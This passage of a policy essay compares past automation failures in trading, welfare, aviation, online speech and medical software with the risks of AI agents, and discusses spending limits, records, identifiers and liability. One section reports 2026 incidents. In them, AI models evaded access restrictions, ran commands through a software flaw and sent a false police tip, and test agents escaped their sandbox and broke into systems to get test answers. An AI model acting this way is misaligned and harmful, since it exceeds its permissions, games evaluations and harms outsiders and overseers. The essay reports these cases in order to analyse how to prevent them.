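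Such a plan would have made it harder for Boeing to expand MCAS unnoticed. If the FAA had approved 0.6 degrees as a limit that Boeing could not exceed without a new review, the change to 2.5 degrees would have required one. But someone would still have had to compare the final software with the limit. The FDA relies on companies to run their own tests and report the results honestly, as the FAA relied on Boeing, but the FDA agrees on the test with the company before the company knows the result.

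### How companies use the plans

The FDA's public list of AI devices had passed 1,200 by the summer of 2025, but only a small minority had an approved change plan. The list did not show which ones did, so anyone counting them had to read each device's public summary. The number was low partly because most of the devices were older than the final guidance. A company must also do extra work at the start to justify updates it may never make, and McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* says the main benefit is avoiding later applications. The plans therefore appeal most to companies that expect to update often.

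Even devices with a plan rarely learn continuously. Usually the company collects data, retrains the model, tests it and releases a new fixed version. The guidance also allows automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals, but those are harder to test. If 100 hospitals each have their own version, the company has to show that 100 models are safe, and some hospitals will have too few patients for a reliable test.

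Boris Babic and three colleagues argued in *Science* in 2019 that regulators were paying too much attention to whether an algorithm was locked, and called for continuous monitoring of its risks instead. Their argument is strong for drift, because a plan covers only the changes a company makes, and a locked model can fail even when the company changes nothing. But monitoring detects a harmful update only after patients have been exposed to it. The two approaches work best together, and in January 2025 FDA draft guidance encouraged companies to include a monitoring plan in their applications.

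### Generative models

A program that looks for one kind of fracture gives a limited range of answers, so a company can test it against a fixed set of scans. A generative model can produce a different paragraph each time and respond to questions its maker never considered. The device company may also have built its product on another supplier's general model. If the supplier changes that model, the medical product may change in ways the device company neither planned nor tested.

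The FDA said in October 2023 that it had not authorised any device that used generative AI. Its advisers discussed such devices in November 2024, and a year later they considered chatbots for mental health. They were concerned about how to test open-ended conversations and how to monitor the chatbots after release.

Many generative products never reach this stage, because the FDA's authority depends largely on what a company intends its product to do. OpenAI introduced a health service within ChatGPT in January 2026 and stated that it was not meant for diagnosis or treatment, though people may still use it for both. The law also exempts some software that advises doctors, if the doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA revised its guidance the same month, widening the range of such software that it would not regulate. This lets useful tools reach doctors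 sooner, but a fluent explanation from a generative model may not show how the model reached its answer, so a doctor who reads it may have done little to check the recommendation.

The EU's AI Act takes an approach similar to the American plans. A high-risk system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that its provider specified in advance and that the original assessment covered. It does need one for other changes that affect its compliance with the act or alter its intended purpose. The provider of a narrow diagnostic tool can tell these two kinds of change apart fairly clearly, but this is much harder for a general model, because a single update can alter thousands of answers and the provider may not know which ones until people start using it.

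## What the cases share and where they differ

After a harm, officials have to recognise that something went wrong before anybody makes a rule about it, so the table gives separate times for the two steps. Recognition here means the first public act in which a body with the power to respond treated the harm as a failure. For Section 230, the harm is the ruling against Prodigy, which Congress set out to undo, and recognition is the House vote of August 1995.

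| Case | Kind of gap | First harm to recognition | Recognition to binding rule | Instrument | Who bore the cost | Still in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash: price limits | No limit on single shares | Same day | 35 days | Trading pauses, then price bands | Investors whose bad trades stood | Yes, in revised form |
| Flash crash: audit trail | No complete record of orders | Same day | 26 months (14 years to full operation) | Shared database | Exchanges and brokers | Yes, but the SEC has proposed replacing it |
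| Knight Capital | Firm broke a clear rule | The following year | Rule came a year before the harm | Pre-trade controls | Mainly Knight | Yes |
| Prodigy and Section 230 | Old categories fitted badly | Just over 2 months | 6 months | Immunity by statute | People harmed by users' posts | Yes, with exceptions |
| Social media design (US) | Immunity written for message boards | No agreed date | No general federal rule yet | Lawsuits and settlements | Users, then companies | Appeals continue |
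| Robodebt | Government broke a clear rule | 4 years 4 months | 8 days to a court declaration; no general framework after 7 years | Court order and settlements | Recipients, then taxpayers | Yes |
| MiDAS | State agency broke federal law | 25 months | 14 months | Compulsory human review | Claimants, then the state | Yes |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Harsh reading of the law, unlawful use of nationality | About 6 years | None, since the court ruling applied directly | Court ruling, flat-rate compensation | Families, then taxpayers | Yes |
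| Boeing 737 MAX | Safety review missed a design change | 4½ months | 21 months | Certification statute | The 346 dead and their families, airlines, Boeing | Yes, with one deadline relaxed |
| Learning medical software | Approval assumed a fixed product | No single first harm | 3 years 8 months | Change plans agreed in advance | Patients, if accuracy drifts | Yes |

Some of these dates are matters of judgement. The Dutch interval runs from 2013, when the risk model started, to October 2019, when the Council of State reversed its position. Measuring either half of the scandal alone would give a different figure.

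Officials recognized the problem fastest in the flash crash. Chesterman recounts that the Treasury secretary was briefing President Obama before share prices had recovered. Recognition took longest in the three benefit cases, where the government that had to admit the mistake also ran the system. In Australia, nearly all of the delay came before the government recognized the problem, so a faster legislature would have saved recipients very little time.

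### Did technology outrun the law?

Knight, the Australian government and Michigan's unemployment agency all broke rules that were already in force, so in those three cases automation plainly did not outrun the law. The software in Robodebt, the Australian case, did not malfunction. The Dutch case is mixed, because the tax office's use of nationality was unlawful, but the highest court had for years accepted the office's demands for full repayment. Investigators still disagree about whether the 737 MAX met the technical rules. The clearest examples of a missing or badly fitting rule are the flash crash, the Prodigy ruling, social media feeds and medical software that learns.

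Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, goes further, arguing that new technology rarely needs new law. He describes a pattern, from the printing press to ChatGPT, in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then legislate. He thinks the resulting statutes protect established firms and push aside general principles, such as those against fraud, that would have worked.

The benefit cases support him on the content of the law, which was good enough, but less on whether people could use it, given how long recipients waited. His argument is weakest for the flash crash, because a judge deciding a negligence claim could not have set a price band for every exchange at once. General law, applied by an ordinary judge, also penalised Prodigy for moderating.

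Slow government may also explain more of the gap than fast technology does. *Does Technology Really Outpace Policy, and Does It Matter?* (2023) sets out 12 arguments for the claim that technology outpaces policy and seven criticisms of it. The supporting arguments concern weaknesses in how governments make policy, mainly in the United States, and those weaknesses would remain even if technology stopped advancing for ten years.

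Still, automation mattered even where the rule was clear. Lawmakers write with a setting in mind, and Kaminski (2023) argues in *Technological “Disruption” of the Law’s Imagined Scene* that the way people use a technology can change that setting. Welfare law assumed that a caseworker would look at a file and perhaps telephone an employer. Caseworkers found many errors this way, although no statute described them as a safeguard.

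Delay was also a safeguard, because it limited the damage a mistake could do before anybody noticed. That damage is roughly the number of cases handled each day multiplied by the number of days until someone notices. Suppose the first convincing complaint arrives after 30 days. A clerk who misapplies a rule in 10 cases a day has made 300 mistakes by then, while software that misapplies the same rule in the same way in 5,000 cases a day has made 150,000. Bennett Moses makes a related point about copyright, where digital copying left the reason for the rule intact but made the rule much easier to break and harder to enforce.

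This reply needs some qualification. Officials, rather than software, removed Australia's investigators, because the projected savings depended on it. Dutch officials also stopped payments to whole groups of families without using the risk model. Still, the reply is largely right. In the cases where the law was clear, the means of detecting violations failed to keep up.

### Narrow limits and broad reforms

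The responses differed in speed. The SEC (2010) approved the first trading pauses for individual shares on 10 June 2010, 35 days after the crash, and expected exchanges to begin using them the next day. Citigroup installed a limit on the value of a whole basket 11 days after its accident. The audit trail took 14 years, and the CFTC spent four and a half years on Regulation AT before withdrawing it.

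Even a narrow limit can take years to reach a durable form. According to Davis Polk's *SEC Approves “Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Tighter Circuit Breakers*, the SEC approved the first version of the permanent design as a pilot on 31 May 2012 and planned to start it the following February. The pilot began in April 2013, almost three years after the crash.

Two cases do not fit the pattern. Boeing's repair to MCAS was narrow, but the MAX was grounded for 20 months. Congress passed its much broader certification act only a month after the FAA lifted the grounding. Section 230 was very broad, but it took six months to go from the House vote to the president's signature.

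The timing probably depended more on how much people had to build and agree on than on how broad the rule was. Each exchange could program its own pause once everyone had agreed on 10 per cent, and an immunity requires nobody to build anything. But Boeing had to show that its new software was safe, and the audit trail needed competing exchanges to build one system and share the cost. They were still fighting over the cost in July 2025, when a court found the SEC's method of dividing it "arbitrary and capricious" but left the database alone (Sidley's *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2025)).

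### Warnings before the harm

In most of the cases, somebody had pointed to the danger in time. Government lawyers in Australia doubted income averaging before Robodebt existed. In 2015, a Boeing engineer asked about a single faulty sensor. Knight's systems sent 97 emails in the hour and a half before trading began.

Organisations need to do more than listen to warnings, which look more reliable in hindsight than they are. Investigators search for warnings after a disaster, but hardly anybody searches the files of a product that turned out well. Suppose, with invented figures, that staff raise serious doubts about 100 of every 200 new systems, and that four of those 100 later cause a disaster while none of the others do. Staff will have warned about every system that caused a disaster, but 96 per cent of the systems they warned about will have caused none. An organisation that stopped work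 after each warning would abandon half its projects.

Some warnings deserve more weight than others. The Australian lawyers gave a specific legal opinion that an outsider could have checked against the statute in an afternoon. Knight's emails referred to an obscure error and went to people who had no reason to treat them as alerts. Waddell & Reed, the fund company whose order set off the flash crash, had even less warning. It had once sold as many futures without causing a crash, though by a slower method.

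At Boeing and in the Australian government, the warning reached people who wanted the project to go ahead, and the outside body that might have stopped them received incomplete information. That could be true of successful projects too, but a duty to pass specific safety or legal doubts to an outsider disrupts a project much less than stopping work does.

### Who got a remedy quickly

After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled nearly 21,000 trades, and on 10 September 2010 the SEC approved clearer procedures for cancelling mistaken trades. Michigan's settlement received final approval more than ten years after MiDAS began, and the last individual Robodebt payments are due 13 years after that scheme started. Most of the money Boeing paid to resolve the criminal charge went to airlines.

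*The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (Coffee, 2012) offers an explanation that fits much of this. Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, argues that investors are numerous, scattered and poorly organised, so smaller groups with more money usually beat them in contests over legislation. Welfare recipients are at least as scattered and have far less money, so his argument should apply even more strongly to them.

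But having money at stake did not always help. Knight lost more than anybody on 1 August 2012 and had to absorb the loss. In the flash crash, investors whose sales narrowly missed the 60 per cent cut-off for cancellation got nothing. By contrast, the Dutch government promised each recognised victim at least €30,000 only 14 months after the court changed its reading of the law, although many families then waited years for the money.

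The kind of loss also affects how long redress takes. An exchange has both sides of a trade in its records and can reverse it in an afternoon. Governments could likewise refund money they had wrongly taken, and Australia agreed to refund everybody within about a year of abandoning averaging. Compensation for a lost home or a breakdown takes much longer because somebody has to establish what happened to each person. Power probably explains more of the delay before the harm is recognized, and the difficulty of measuring the harm explains more of the delay afterwards.

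### Early choices about liability

A statute replaced the Prodigy ruling in less than a year and has been in force for 30 years. Europe chose conditional protection for hosts in 2000 and kept it in the Digital Services Act. The survival of both approaches suggests that a liability rule can last whether or not it was the better one.

Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, explains why American statutes are hard to change. A bill can be blocked at many points, and legislators with little time prefer new problems to ones they believe they have solved. Those who benefit from a law also organise to defend it. Firms that have paid to comply with a strict rule may come to like it, since new competitors have to pay as well. Romano quotes Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, describing burdensome regulation as "a bit of a moat around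 our business".

Dickinson's main example is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which Congress aimed at people who broke into government and financial computers. The act punished anyone who "exceeds authorized access", and in 1996 Congress extended it to practically every computer connected to the internet. On one reading, a worker who checked personal email on an office computer against company policy committed a federal offence. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in 2021, by six votes to three, in a case about a police officer who had searched a licence-plate database for private reasons.

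Section 230 was arguably too lenient and the computer crime law too harsh, and both remained in force after the conditions Congress had in mind had changed. Dickinson blames the spread of computers for most of the trouble. This somewhat understates Congress's part, because its 1996 amendment extended the computer crime law to ordinary machines.

The counterexamples come mostly from courts. Dutch judges abandoned their own strict reading of childcare law, and Michigan's highest court allowed damages that the state had argued were unavailable. American judges are now narrowing Section 230, while bills to repeal it make little progress. An interpretation seems easier to reverse than a statute, if somebody can afford to bring the case. The Prodigy case suggests that acting early also helps, before an industry has grown up around the rule.

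### Rules made after a crisis

Several of these rules followed a scandal or a crash, which some scholars regard as the worst time to legislate. Romano, a Yale law professor, calls her version of this view the "iron law" of financial regulation. *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation* argues that Congress acts in a crisis, when it knows little about the causes. It adopts "off-the-rack solutions" that fit poorly, and their flaws are then very hard to remove.

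Romano's 2024 paper tests part of this on 25 banking statutes, passed between 1927 and 2010, that a federal agency had listed as the most important. She counted a statute as crisis-driven if Congress passed it during one of three financial crises or within two years after the crisis ended. Those periods cover a quarter of the years but include 10 of the 25 statutes, and her tests suggest the clustering was not due to chance. The crisis statutes were also more complex and more restrictive, and more regulation followed them, though one of the three crises had a much weaker effect than the others.

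This is decent evidence that crises lead to more regulation. Romano acknowledges that it isn't evidence that the regulation is bad, since a rule that makes a banking crisis less likely may be very valuable. The ten statutes also come from only three crises, so the effective sample is smaller than ten.

Coffee agrees that these laws follow crises but draws nearly the opposite lesson. Scattered investors usually lose political fights, and a crisis is their only chance to win because an ambitious politician can then gain votes by organising them. Once the public loses interest, the industry regains its influence. Regulators then apply the reform half-heartedly, and eventually legislators weaken it. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He thinks most flaws in crisis laws disappear quickly in its second half, and he worries more that the useful parts disappear too.

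The trading cases partly support both Romano and Coffee. As Romano's theory would predict, the 2010 pauses reused an existing idea, since exchanges had been halting the whole market in a similar way since the 1980s, and they had faults. But regulators fixed those faults without much difficulty, which the theory would not lead one to expect. Regulation AT fits Coffee's curve well, since it began with a unanimous vote and was withdrawn four and a half years later. The audit trail fits the curve only partly. Regulators have removed personal information, and according to Randall the SEC's new plan would cut operating costs by more than $100 million a year, but brokers would keep reporting nearly everything else. Much will depend on money. Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says*, reported in August that the SEC still had to evaluate whether it had the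 resources to take over the system.

Romano proposes giving crisis laws an expiry date, so that legislators must review them when they know more (The Regulatory Review's *Improving Crisis-driven Financial Regulation*, 2013). The six-year pilot of the price bands served much the same purpose. If Coffee is right, though, an expiry date also gives a well-organised industry a chance to let a reform lapse. The bands were fairly safe from this because exchanges and brokers also wanted them, but a duty to compensate welfare recipients would have fewer supporters.

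Both theories may also overstate the role of crises. In *Financial Crises and Legislation*, Ohlrogge (2022) ranked statutes using citations, much as a search engine ranks pages, and found that the crisis pattern fits securities laws strongly but banking laws far less. Romano considers the resulting list of banking statutes unsuitable for testing her theory, so the two disagree partly about which laws count as important. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) also argues against treating panic as the main cause and identifies other triggers, such as elections and mergers.

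Outside finance, exceptions are easy to find. Congress gave the FDA its power over change plans before a learning device had caused a disaster, and it passed Section 230 after a single ruling by a trial judge.

### What a comparison of disasters leaves out

These cases are well documented because they went badly. If Citigroup's hard blocks had stopped all of the mistaken order instead of most of it, there would have been no fine, no published notice and no case to compare. Many brokers' controls have probably worked since 2011 without leaving any such record. The cases can therefore show how a safeguard fails, but they are very little help in estimating how often it fails. A safeguard with many well-known failures may still be the best one available. Airliner certification is an example, given its safety record before and after the MAX.

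The sample is also small and lopsided. Most of the cases are American, and the others come from rich democracies with independent courts and a free press. A benefits scandal in a country without these might never get an entry in the recognition column. With so few cases, one more exception to any of the four patterns would weaken that pattern considerably.

Lawmakers and regulators also risk preparing only for the last accident. Price bands designed after the 2010 flash crash made prices worse for some funds in 2015. Congress tightened the approval of aircraft designs, but the next alarming failure of a MAX was a panel that came off because of a production fault. Michigan now requires weekly wage records, which will stop false accusations based on averaging but not those based on some other bad inference. General rules avoid this problem more often. The market access rule described Knight's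 accident quite well before it happened, though Knight's managers did not see that it described their firm.

People who write about AI policy often draw on history, but they disagree about which history to use. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025) surveys several recent books. Verity Harding looks to the space race, in vitro fertilisation and the internet; Waqar Zaidi to aviation and atomic energy; and Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson to a thousand years of technical progress. An author who starts from the atomic bomb will probably recommend different policies from one who starts from fertility clinics.

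Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even if the two are as different as critics often say, because it can offer a framework for thinking about strategy, record approaches that failed, or make a radical proposal seem possible. This defence is sensible, but none of these uses establishes that a remedy will work in its new setting. The cases here are best suited to recording failures.

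Bennett Moses describes a 1955 English case in which the court had to choose between two analogies. One rule decided when and where a contract began if somebody accepted an offer by telephone, and another applied to acceptance by post. A telex message was instant, like a call, and written, like a letter. The judges applied the telephone rule, though she thinks there was a good argument for the postal one. They had to decide which similarity mattered for that rule, and anybody who compares an AI agent with a trading program has to decide which similarities matter for each remedy.

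## Which responses carry over to AI agents

Speed is the most obvious similarity between an AI agent and a trading program, since either can repeat a mistake thousands of times before anybody notices. Their differences matter more for choosing remedies. Every order a trading program sends has to go through a trading venue, which can reject it. An agent built on a language model may search the web, write and run code, fill in forms and spend money during a single task, and no one organisation can see all of it.

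An agent's behaviour is also less stable than that of Robodebt's software, which divided annual income by 26 for as long as the government ran it. An agent's actions depend on its underlying model, its written instructions (the prompt) and its tools, such as a browser or a payment card, and a change to any of these can change what it does. The model often belongs to another company, which can update it without the user doing anything.

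Most of the earlier systems had an obvious regulator, such as the FAA for aircraft or the SEC for brokers. An AI agent may not, because the same agent can book a flight, sell shares and answer a patient's question. Agents also interact with each other. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) argues that agents that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, so testing each one alone is not enough. This problem predates AI agents, since most of the trading programs in the flash crash were also behaving normally.

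### Incidents in 2026

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by Anthropic's Claude models during testing and internal use. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies.

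*Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (IANS, 2026) describes a case in which a model told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that in another case, a model under test submitted visa applications. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and less serious than that of the hacking incidents it had reported in July and September.

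OpenAI had a worse incident in July. Experimental models in a cybersecurity test bypassed controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports the state's allegation that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents reached five customer datasets, and Hugging Face concluded that they were trying to get the answers to the test.

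These incidents happened at AI developers, which sometimes remove safeguards during testing, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in ordinary businesses. But they show that an agent will sometimes work around a restriction when it should stop.

### An order repeated 3,720 times

Many failures will probably be more ordinary than a break-in. Suppose a company that runs a few clinics uses an agent to restock supplies. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the agent orders 50 boxes of gloves for $400. The supplier accepts the order, but a change to the company's email settings has sent the confirmation to a folder the agent cannot read, so the agent records the order as failed and tries the next of the 60 suppliers on its list.

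It keeps placing an order every minute, restarting the list each hour, until staff arrive at eight on Monday morning. In those 62 hours it places 3,720 orders worth $1,488,000.

Knight Capital's program had much the same fault, because it never received confirmation that its customers' orders were complete. But exchanges could see Knight sending a flood of orders. Here, each supplier receives one ordinary order an hour and doesn't know about the other 59.

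### Hard limits and automatic pauses

A limit on the size of each order would not help the clinics, because every order is for only $400. A limit of $5,000 a day would block the thirteenth order, but the count would reset at midnight, so the agent would place 12 orders on each of four calendar days and spend $19,200. If reaching the limit also paused the agent until a person restarted it, spending would stop at $4,800.

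The limit has to work outside the model. An instruction in the prompt such as "never spend more than $5,000 a day" is only more text for the model to process, and it may fail in unusual conditions. A payment card that declines charges over the limit works whatever the model does. Card networks and banks can therefore block a purchasing agent's payments much as an exchange can block a trading algorithm's orders. In September 2025, Google and a group of payment and technology companies announced a protocol under which a user digitally signs a "mandate" setting out what an agent may buy. But many suppliers bill businesses at the end of the month, so there would be no card charge to decline when the agent places an order.

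The best evidence for limits outside the model comes from trading. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three language models a fake headline about a share they held, and all three sold everything. In a simulated market with 400 agents that made the same decisions, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. In a separate test without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash from 9.2 per cent, about the size of the 2010 crash, to 17.3 per cent.

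The price bands that American exchanges adopted after 2010 never triggered a pause in 300 runs with the fake headline. Two controls on the agents themselves removed both effects. One froze orders without waiting for the language model to respond, and the other enforced a fixed limit on losses. The simulation probably overstates the danger in a real market, where traders are more varied, because large numbers of its agents reacted in the same way, but it is still a good reason not to rely on the exchange's controls alone.

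Wang and Saxena also examined 15 academic designs for trading agents and found that none described a way to halt trading without involving the model. Seven of the designs had public code, and none of those seven enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. The code could not send real orders, so this does not show that commercial products lack such limits. Wang and Saxena also cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72 per cent of American banks had no way to shut off an AI model, or no procedure for reporting its failures.

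Limits work best on things that software can count. A cap on spending or on the number of messages wouldn't stop an agent from sending a false police tip, because a tip is free to send and even one is too many. To prevent it, a firm would have to list the sites an agent may visit and the actions it may take, and block everything else. That is sensible for an agent that only buys gloves, but much of the appeal of a general agent is that it can handle tasks nobody listed.

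### Controls at the firm that uses the agent

The firm knows what the agent is for, so it can set more precise controls than a bank can. ESMA tells trading firms to check that child orders do not add up to more than the parent order. The clinics could do the same by blocking any purchase that would take the total on order above the 50 boxes they need. That check would have stopped the second order on Friday evening.

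Singapore has written the fullest guidance on such controls. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the digital ministry's announcement that January, presented the framework as the first of its kind. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* describes the main steps for a firm, which are to assess the risks and limit an agent's powers, make humans accountable at critical points, apply technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train its users. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, including agents they get from someone else.

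Britain has mostly asked existing regulators to apply existing law. Its data protection regulator said in January 2026 that organisations remain responsible for how their agents handle personal data. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) supports much of this approach but calls for an updated legal framework for agents.

Accountability at critical points often means asking a person to approve an action. A manager at the clinics could easily approve two or three purchases a week. If the agent began asking every minute, an alert manager would notice that something was wrong, but a tired one might approve all the requests at once from a phone, much as Citigroup's trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with one click.

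A firm's tests can also go out of date without the firm changing anything. Suppose the clinics tested their agent in March, when it gave up after three failed orders, and the model's supplier released a more persistent version in June. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, describe a similar problem at a hypothetical hedge fund, where an update to a bought-in model changes the fund's results although no single component has broken. They argue that a single check before launch cannot work for agents that keep changing, and recommend continuous monitoring.

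Few firms may be ready for that. Aldridge and Krawciw found that only 24 of 75 large American money managers that disclosed using AI reported a formal policy for governing it. Some of the others may have policies not mentioned in their filings, but money managers have more compliance staff than a chain of clinics, which may be even less prepared. Employees may also use agents their managers don't know about, and no control applies to those.

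Developers can supply some controls themselves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that looks for attempts to escape a testing environment. When it detects one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Combining a hard block with an automatic pause is a good design, but because the software looks for signs of an escape, it would not flag a purchase of gloves from an approved supplier.

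### Records and identifiers

On Monday morning the clinics would need a record showing every order, the information the agent had when placing it, and the model and prompt versions in use. With that record, someone could find the missing confirmations in an hour or so. Without it, staff might blame the model and leave the email settings unchanged. Knight's staff made a similar mistake when they removed the code that was working.

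Organisations that use high-risk systems under the EU AI Act will generally have to keep such logs for at least six months. The act does not list buying supplies as a high-risk use, so it would not require the clinics to keep them.

Outsiders may not know that they are dealing with an agent, or whose it is. The model that wrote to the police left the name and contact fields blank. Alan Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that agents carry identifiers, so that people affected by an agent could trace it to someone responsible. The US standards agency, NIST, began work on standards for agents in February 2026, including ways to identify them. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025, alleging that Perplexity's shopping agent passed itself off as an ordinary web browser. Perplexity argued that an agent acting for a customer should have the same access as the customer.

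An identifier alone may not show who is responsible for an AI agent. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that current technical systems can establish that an agent exists and has permission to use a service, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether that person validly gave it authority. The paper proposes an independent registry that would link each agent to an identified person or company and to machine-readable terms. Software would check those terms before the agent acted, and cancelling them would end its authority.

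That would help the glove suppliers, who could refuse orders from an agent with no registered owner. But a registry is less useful the more agents it misses, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework as one of the framework's limits. The Consolidated Audit Trail took 14 years even though American regulators already knew every exchange and broker that had to report. Agents, by contrast, can run on a private computer in any country. If the registry also recorded what each agent did, it would reveal far more about people's lives than the records of share trades that provoked the dispute over privacy.

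A cheaper version would leave the detailed records with each firm and require only an identifier that leads to the firm. It would not reveal a fault spread across 60 suppliers while it was happening, but it would let any one of those suppliers telephone the clinics on Saturday.

### Who pays

By default, the clinics would probably owe the money. Nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which lets programs make a binding contract even if no person reviewed the transaction. The clinics could argue that an order was a mistake and that the supplier had reason to know it. That argument is weak for the first order but much stronger for the fiftieth identical order in fifty hours.

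Judges may find the law of mistake hard to apply to a language model. In 2020 Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that two programs had made at about 250 times the market price. To decide whether one side knew of the other's mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the program. Nobody writes the rule that leads an AI agent to, for example, order more gloves, so a court would have to look at someone else's knowledge, perhaps that of the person who set the agent up.

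Courts have more easily rejected companies' attempts to blame their software. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. When he sued, the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded him about C$812. The decision does not bind other courts, but it applies the ordinary principle that a company is responsible for the information on its website, however it produces it. California has gone further by statute. Since January 2026, defendants there that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously.

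*Mobley v. Workday* concerns the company that supplies the software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at employers that used Workday's screening tools, and says he was turned down every time because of his race, age and disabilities. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let him argue that Workday was the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another, because they had delegated part of their hiring to it. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action. These were early rulings, and neither found that Workday had discriminated. If the reasoning survives, a supplier could be directly liable for discrimination when its customers delegate a task to it that anti-discrimination law regulates.

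It would not help the clinics much, because buying gloves is not such a job. Their claim against the agent's supplier would depend mostly on the contract, which may cap damages at the fees they have paid. At $200 a month, a year's fees would be $2,400, while the orders came to nearly $1.5 million. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. Blycha and colleagues note that it takes account of a product's ability to keep learning after sale. But only individuals can claim under it, mainly for injury, damaged property and lost data, so a company with too many gloves could not use it.

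Leaving the loss with the clinics gives them a good reason to set a spending limit, though a similar incentive was not enough to prevent Knight's losses. Liability gives less protection to people outside the transaction. A hospital that cannot buy gloves that weekend because the agent has emptied 60 warehouses may be unable to recover its losses from the clinics, because it has no contract with them and courts are generally reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss.

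Some lawyers therefore favour strict liability, under which whoever deploys an agent pays for the harm it causes, even if they were careful. Blycha and colleagues warn that firms could not manage or insure that risk without better ways of tracing what agents do. They also think ordinary negligence covers more than many firms assume. Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, and after so many published incidents, a firm can hardly claim it could not have foreseen that an agent might exceed its instructions.

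California is testing how far existing law applies to AI developers. On 16 November 2026, its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate AI agents. The state alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and ignored signs of escapes in the preceding weeks (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed 27 such incidents.

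OpenAI replied that it had published a technical report and an independent one, notified the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards. It also said California was singling it out over a problem that every major AI developer has found. No court has yet tested the allegations. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If a judge counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, though a judge could count violations differently. California is also seeking orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models, and these would matter more than the money.

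### Notice and appeal for people affected

Europeans already have rights over automated decisions under the GDPR, and California is introducing similar ones. From 1 January 2027, the state's privacy regulations will require many businesses to tell people before using automated technology for significant decisions, such as hiring or lending. They must also let people opt out or, in many cases, offer them an appeal to a human.

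These rights suit a system that makes one identifiable decision, such as refusing a loan, but an agent may affect someone through many small steps. If the clinics also let their agent arrange staff shifts, it might offer one nurse slightly fewer hours each week because she replies to messages slowly. No single week's rota would seem worth appealing, but after six months her income could be a fifth lower. A duty to give notice would have to depend on the total effect on her, which someone would have to measure.

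Other people affected have no relationship with the agent's owner. Anyone who matched the description in the false police tip would not have known that an AI system had sent it. Anthropic could not have warned them in time unless it knew what its model had done.

For agents, it may be more useful for outsiders to notify the owner than the reverse. A supplier puzzled by hourly orders on a Saturday needs a contact who can stop the agent. Since July 2026, California has similarly required driverless-car companies to provide a dedicated telephone line for the emergency services. A small firm may not be able to answer calls all weekend, but its agent could at least pause when a supplier reports a problem. The firm would then need some protection against rivals who send false reports to stop its agent, much as people send false takedown notices to platforms.

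### Changes approved in advance

The FDA's change plans for medical software could be adapted to an AI purchasing agent. The supplier would state in the plan that it expected to update the model every month. Before each update, the supplier would test the new version on the same set of purchasing tasks, some with missing confirmations, and release it only if it placed duplicate orders no more often than the approved version. Adding a new tool would require a new review.

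As with medical software, the tests would need to be large. If a version of an agent has a one-in-1,000 chance of repeating an order on any task, there is about a 61 per cent chance that the error won't appear in a test of 500 tasks. A customer that runs 10,000 tasks a year would have about ten repeated orders a year on average.

Agents also come in too many configurations to test them all. Three versions of a model, ten prompts and eight tools that a customer can switch on or off give 7,680 combinations. A plan for a general agent would therefore work better if it set outer limits, such as how much the agent can spend and which systems it can reach, and let behaviour vary within them, much like capping MCAS at 0.6 degrees instead of approving every line of its code.

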